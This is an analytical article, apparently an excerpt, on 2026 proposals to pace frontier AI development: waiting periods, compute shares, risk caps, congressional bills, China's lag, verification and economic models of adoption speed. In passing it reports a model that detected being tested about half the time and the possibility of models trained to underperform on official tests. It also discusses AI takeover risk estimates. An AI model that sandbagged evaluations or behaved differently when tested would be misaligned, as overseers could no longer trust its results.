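| Lag before a new model may assist AI research | 14 days (Anthropic), 60–90 days (Amodei's proposed law), 9 months (AI Futures Project) | When each model finished training, and what staff use it for |
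| Cap on assessed risk | For example, less than 1% existential risk a month | The company's models, security, safeguards and emergency plans |
| Capability thresholds | Safeguards proven before each threshold | Test scores of unreleased models, and how well staff can monitor them |

The AI Futures Project would enforce a halt by requiring companies to use all their computers to run existing models for customers. Companies would keep their income, and the public could still use chatbots. Companies could also prepare for the end of the halt by generating training data, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group considers a halt a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation.

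Minimum shares would let some research continue. A company with 100,000 AI chips would use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 to make its models more capable. Companies could get around the customer share by paying an outside firm to generate training data with their models, or by training on customers' conversations, so the rule would forbid both.

The share for safety is harder to police, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. The group would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used these computers to improve its models' capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But researchers might avoid using the company's newest code in experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start with a share of about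 5 per cent and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

A lag forces researchers to work with older models. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model they may use has this fraction of the newest model's time horizon:

fraction = 2^(−lag in months ÷ 3.6)

That is about 92 per cent after 14 days, 68 per cent after 60 days and 18 per cent after nine months. The faster AI improves, the more a given lag slows research. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to slow research only slightly. With a long lag, the public could also get a model before its developer uses it for research, which would give outsiders time to find its faults.

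Under a cap on risk, several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government would act on their weighted average. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. The AI Futures Project first called a well-run version of this system ideal, but by December it preferred limits on the computing power used for AI research.

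OpenAI suggested setting its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the N tokens)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and that passing the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate, but it depends on the choice of text and does not directly show whether a model can hack or deceive, so the other tests would matter more.

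All these rules require someone to look inside the companies. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators could publish their findings. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions.

### Bills in Congress

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in detail:

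- Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release.
- Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decided so.
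- Officials could block a model that passed a capability threshold if its safeguards had not improved to match.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require AI companies to report incidents to the government and to establish a formal procedure for responding to them, ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Lieu pointed out that the Commerce Department had needed an export law to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. His bill is meant to help officials stop an AI system after something goes wrong, whereas Amodei's waiting period would slow development beforehand.

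Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued that the ban would also cover today's AI. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

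Any of these bills would be hard to pass. In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. 80,000 Hours thinks narrower measures could win that many votes, and suggests protecting models from theft, strengthening export controls and possibly requiring companies to report incidents.

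In the meantime, companies can act voluntarily. In September, the lead writers of three state AI safety laws urged them to coordinate a slowdown, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)).

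### Would the time be used well?

Amodei had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he saw no good use for the time. He said that studying the dangers of AI with 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study these dangers directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

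His concrete proposals would gain much less time than that. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates their effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If companies applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

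Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are medians or single estimates from one uncertain model, so the agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that either is right.

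Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its other research continues. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead while doing little to slow AI as a whole.

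Anthropic seems to be using the time for safety. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a similar effort (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). A company can make real progress on security in a few months, but nobody knows how long alignment will take, though Lifland believes it will need many years.

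OpenAI's conduct also shows that companies may not act on what they learn from extra testing. After OpenAI paused its biggest training run, outside testers reported that they could not tell whether its new model, Astra, was safe. About half the time, the model detected that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

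Extra time for research is probably worth more later, when researchers have stronger models to study and to help with the work. The AI Futures Project warns that a fixed limit on computing power gains most of its time too early, while AI is still relatively weak. A long halt is also risky because, if companies kept adding chips during it, they could advance very quickly once it ended.

Slowing AI down also has drawbacks, much like delays in approving new drugs. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take the claims about self-improving AI seriously but are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they recommend preparing for pacing now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that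 if AI research passes a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. That plan would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, but it depends on someone noticing in time that AI research has passed the threshold.

### Would China catch up?

Amodei accepts that a slowdown by democracies alone can last only as long as their lead over China. President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has estimated that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

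The size of the American lead depends partly on what Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average. It also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute attributes most of the difference between the expected and actual lead to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for American companies to show which methods work.

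If this is right, slowing frontier development in the US would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. But direct evidence on distillation is scarce, so these figures are rough.

American companies have tried to make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. But software developers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and a Chinese company can train on those. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a single campaign by Alibaba, aimed partly at software engineering. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so China's dependence on American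 models is least reassuring there.

Theft could matter more than copying. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might give China a stronger model to steal. If they improved their security during a slowdown, their lead could even grow.

The figures suggest that the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period without Chinese cooperation and stay ahead. Lifland's estimates imply a delay of two to five months, which would leave some of a seven-month lead even if Chinese companies continued at full speed. The figures do not support a pause of several years by the United States alone.

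The objection may persist regardless of the numbers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently trailed for a year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. If no lead ever counts as large enough, the policy of getting further ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down.

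### Can anyone verify a slowdown?

Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Anthropic will also decide when its safety work is good enough to begin training. It had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably genuine, but investors cannot use the filing to judge whether the safety work was adequate.

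Another weakness of the 14-day wait is that Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts as safety research rather than capabilities work. Embedded evaluators could challenge its decisions if they saw enough of the work. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October report were an earlier example of this problem.

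Mowshowitz also expects a determined company to comply only on paper with a requirement for risk assessments. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another for its own use.

Auditors inside a company could check a limit on computing power by comparing the company's records with what its computers were doing, and employees could report cheating. A limit on capability would be harder to check, because capability is harder to measure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. A company could train a model to do badly on the official test, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could expose this by training the model further on the tested skill to see what it can do.

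There are also few qualified inspectors. The discussion on *ModelTalk* described METR as having a monopoly on trust and mentioned a figure of $10 million for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

An agreement with China would need stronger checks, because a government can hide a data centre or tamper with equipment. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor traffic between computers, and modifications that let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers still have to develop much of this equipment. An agreement could also fail if a country kept a large stock of chips that inspectors did not know about.

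### Who should decide?

Critics suspect the companies of asking for rules that suit them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies with many lawyers will write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry controls its own regulator.

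Amodei's proposal partly protects against this. It covers only companies near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, and it would let officials stop Anthropic's own training. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. But a newcomer approaching the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators while it was trying to catch up. An exemption from competition law could also help the leading companies if they used it to agree on more than safety.

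The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the day of the second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches notes that the company released several new products on schedule around its stock-market listing. It postponed a training run that customers could not see, and is holding back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve. Commercial motives are a good reason to demand independent checks, but they do not show that the danger is unreal. Employees, state legislators and researchers with no shares to sell have given similar warnings.

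A cap on assessed risk gives officials more room to favour one company or punish another than a limit on computing power does. The limit applies equally to every company, and inspectors could often tell whether a company had broken it. Amodei would make officials follow a defined procedure before blocking a model. Lifland supports giving officials the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

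Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to 80,000 Hours. This supports letting elected officials decide whether to slow development, a decision that company executives make for now. The result does not show how much delay voters would accept, or which of these rules they would choose.

### The case for a full halt

Some critics object that pacing still lets development continue. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might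 separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

In November Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Their detailed plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which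 world leaders set aside politics and greed.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first objection would be much weaker if China joined the pause and inspectors could verify it, but the other two would remain. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain how the company would discover this in time.

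## Economic models of how fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Whether slowing a dangerous technology makes it safer depends partly on how the danger arises. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources. State hazard builds up for as long as people have the technology. A steamboat boiler, for example, could burst in any month it was in use. Step hazard comes from each advance, however long the advance takes. Making the first mirror bacterium would carry this hazard whether biologists took five years or fifty.

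Economists measure both as a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance of a catastrophe this month if none has happened yet. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Suppose a company takes an AI model through ten levels of capability. Each month adds 0.01 to the hazard, and so does each move to a higher level.

| Path | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability |
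|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Half speed, with no new protection | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Half speed, with safety research that halves both hazards | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 14% |

Slowing down doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. The slower path is safer only if the extra time lets people cut the hazards by more than a third. The economic models differ mainly in how they assume the extra time helps.

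### Learning by waiting

One reason to wait is that society may find out whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power, as when a better language model writes better disinformation.

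Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes its disaster after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous after *t* quiet years is:

0.2e^(−0.05*t*) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8)

This gives about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt it first, and the rest should follow, slowly to begin with and then faster.

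Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. If a disaster causes a yearly loss that grows for ever at the technology's growth rate, *g*, and people discount the future at 4 per cent a year, the present value of the losses is 1 ÷ (0.04 − *g*) times the first year's loss. That is 71 times when the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and 500 times when it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth therefore greatly increases the present value of the losses from an irreversible disaster, while a few years' delay matters little because the benefits will keep growing for so long. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

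These figures are sensitive to the discount rate. At 6 per cent, the two multiples would be 29 and 45, so faster growth would raise the cost of a disaster by about half instead of sevenfold. The result also applies only when the damage exceeds everything the technology produces in that sector. When the damage is smaller, people would eventually want the technology even after a disaster, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should then be faster when growth is faster.

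Without regulation, firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to use it. A single tax on all sectors would delay adoption without changing this order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most harmful sectors from adopting the technology until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although Utah's sandbox does the opposite by letting chosen companies in.

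### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few people use the technology. Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He considers what happens if people instead learn only from real use, as doctors did with the rarer side effects of drugs.

His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to adopt the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so full adoption is certain to reveal any harm.

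Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 1 in 4. If people can learn from use and then stop, immediate full adoption is worthwhile up to a higher limit:

(1 + 0.9) × 1 ÷ (4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 39 per cent

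Between 25 and 39 per cent, society accepts an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it learns. (In the general formula, the January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign where its own equations imply the plus.)

If nobody can reverse the adoption, full adoption at the start is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15 per cent. At 25 per cent, society should begin with half the possible users, which gives it an even chance of discovering any harm before the rest adopt. Limited use can therefore be better than waiting even when harm is irreversible, though not when the chance of harm is very high.

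Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar process. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a sandbox, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that a tax on harm cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one expects.

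The argument for learning by using is strongest for harms that appear quickly and stay small while few people are exposed. It would have failed for asbestos, because the cancers appear long after exposure and wider use would not have made them appear sooner. It also fails if a catastrophe is the first clear sign of danger.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning, from greater scale and from the passage of time. In its model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may go too fast because it cares less about harm than society does or gains more if the technology succeeds.

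Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit for a regulator that does not know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would itself scale the technology, given the evidence so far, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may choose any scale below the limit, and the regulator sets the next limit using new evidence.

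Their first theorem is that this speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. A policy's worst case is the result it would give with the firm whose private knowledge and motives are worst for society under that policy. No tax or other scheme of payments has a better worst case than the speed limit. Intuitively, a firm can depart from the limit only by going slower, and since it worries less about harm than society does, anything that makes it hold back would be a good reason for society to hold back too.

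Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep to its policy, which matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give in later will behave differently now. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well for every kind of firm and better for some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case guarantee.

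The theorems are a good argument for a particular kind of rule, but they do not show how fast the limit should rise. To calculate that, the regulator needs to know how likely the technology is to be dangerous, how bad the harm would be and how quickly evidence will arrive. The worst-case analysis covers only what the regulator does not know about the firm, so a regulator that wrongly believes the technology is safe will set the limit too high. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's level, which is difficult for AI.

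### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Time can also let people develop protection, as most of the 2026 proposals to slow AI assume. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will come more than a year late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival from taking the lead.

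The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 the group described the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually every mental task. It supposed that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, the chance might fall to about 40 per cent, which for three companies averages roughly 1 per cent per company per month. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment.

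In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The total doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both the state and step hazards of every later model.

The most powerful model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety research, which means a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 per cent per company. The time needed to get from one to the other follows in three steps:

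- The required cut is 2.82 ÷ 0.0492, or about 57-fold.
- A 57-fold cut takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
- With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole cut takes about 17 months (17.2 before rounding).

The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12, and it also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research were only 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumed, the cut would use all 30 months. If it were any less productive, the company could not keep both promises under any rule.

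Gan then looked for a plan that would work. In the simplest one, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it can do as much capability research as half did at the start. The company can then follow its original path a year late while devoting seven-eighths of its computing power to safety.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for full-speed development under the original assumptions. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The company provides no services for the first 30 months, so customers bear the loss early and someone else would have to pay for the company's computers. If safety research is as productive as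 Gan assumed, customers lose only 4.1 per cent under another version of the plan, which also leaves a risk of about 8 per cent.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Gan inferred the effect from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, treating that cut as the result of a 12-month pause. On that basis, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan also chose the ceiling so that one simple way of enforcing it would use up exactly the year available. The 8 per cent therefore follows from forecasters' judgments and is not an estimate of the real danger.

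Gan also cites lower estimates, with the group Samotsvety giving a 25 per cent chance of AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers giving medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates cover different periods and events, so they cannot simply replace the 75 per cent. A lower starting risk would not change the required productivity in Gan's calculation, because the ceiling would fall in proportion.

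A monthly ceiling on the hazard also limits total risk less than it appears to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. Under the plan, the chance is much lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

### When slowing down backfires

Gan also calculated that if safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at every dangerous level. Under the same assumption, requiring researchers to use AI models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end, when state hazard is highest.

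By contrast, if the company pauses early, its computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it. The benefit of an early pause depends on step hazard being the same at any speed. If rapid advances are more dangerous than slow ones, the burst of progress after a pause could cancel the benefit. The AI Futures Project worries about long halts for this reason.

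In Gan's basic scenario, extra time is worth more early than late, contrary to what the AI Futures Project expects. A year's pause at the very start, devoted largely to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. No later start does better, because early knowledge protects every model that follows. Waiting becomes clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to pause is around month nine, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

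### Two firms and a shared disaster

Gan's first model represents the rival as a deadline. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only when at least one firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

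A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The last column shows the hazard when α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half.

| Hazard | What the firms do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either race or keep pace with safety | 0.5 to 1 |
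| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keep pace with safety, because racing for ever is no longer stable | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both kept pace with safety, but if one is certain to race, the other does best to race too. This resembles the position of the AI companies whose leaders backed a slowdown in September 2026 while most kept going. The resemblance does not prove that they are in the middle range, because companies in the low range would also race, whatever their leaders said.

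Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, the firms keep pace with safety only if this delay is short enough. Evaluators inside AI companies could help if rivals learned promptly of any breach.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. A disaster that would harm the public far more than it harms the firms can therefore fall in the low range, where firms race even though society would want them to slow down. The model also fixes the speed of safety research, so firms cannot make themselves safer by investing in it.

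### How much competition adds to speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used the AI Futures Project's scenario to estimate how much faster companies move when racing than under a common rule. By this estimate, three racing companies complete the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint gain, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

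The difference comes from how much safety a company demands before it will accept another month's delay. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of receiving profits later. A racing company demands 8.3 points. About half a point of the increase comes from ignoring the two-thirds of the hazard added by its own speed that falls on its rivals. The remaining 7.5 points come from the prize for commercial leadership, which the company is more likely to win if it arrives early.

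Gan did not measure the strength of that contest, but set it high enough that companies in the model devote half their computing power to capability research. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the assumed danger. Averaged over two methods of calculation, that share is 65 per cent when full-speed development is assumed to have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent when the assumed chance is 25 per cent.

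Requiring more safety research would help less than it might seem, partly because safer companies would race harder. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk in a race would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

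Comparing Gan's two papers shows how much the effect of a delay depends on how the time is used. If a common rule delays completion by 12 months but safety research stays at 5 per cent, the risk falls only to 47 per cent. The earlier plan also delays completion by 12 months but devotes all spare computing power to safety. If safety research is equally productive, the risk under that plan falls to 2 per cent.

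### Agreements between countries

The rival may also be another country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

If both countries agree to pause, their computing power still grows, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower that secretly restarted would need to reach the leader's level. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have less time to discover the breach, so deterring it would take more monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only while it costs less than the country gains from the agreement.

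In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so the agreement holds for about 19 months. If both countries also committed to equal safety research, it would hold for about 25 months, and if monitoring cost half as much, it would hold for about 32 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement.

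These dates depend on how much each country values survival and control, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for choosing those values. The benefit of a pause is also uncertain, because it depends on when the danger ends. After a joint pause of 24 months, the global risk is 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes development, but 79 per cent if it lasts until both have finished. Gan uses the first assumption, reasoning that the first country to finish might be able to protect everyone.

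A country acting alone can also make its own companies safer while making the world less safe. In this model, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country slows its companies most in the final stages, when AI is most dangerous. This gives a less careful rival time to catch up, which raises global risk.

### What the models leave out

None of these models separates winners from losers within a society. They add up output, damage, services or profits, so a large enough gain for some people can outweigh any loss to others. An economist using this method could have approved English enclosure based on the wheat harvest alone. The models also omit Polanyi's concern, the time that displaced people need to find other work. Acemoglu and Lensman mention mass unemployment as one possible form of damage, but workers in their model do not retrain or move.

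In the models that include a regulator, the regulator seeks what is best for society and can enforce its rules. Nobody lobbies it, and it does not depend on the companies for evidence. Gan acknowledges that the first paper idealises enforcement and the measurement of hazard. A company limited to a fixed share of its computing power might also respond by buying more computers.

The models also simplify catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, although many would give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of extinction. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the services lost through delay separately, without deciding how to weigh one against the other. Gan's model treats a medicine that arrives a year late as a lost service like any other, so it does not count the patients who die waiting for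 it.
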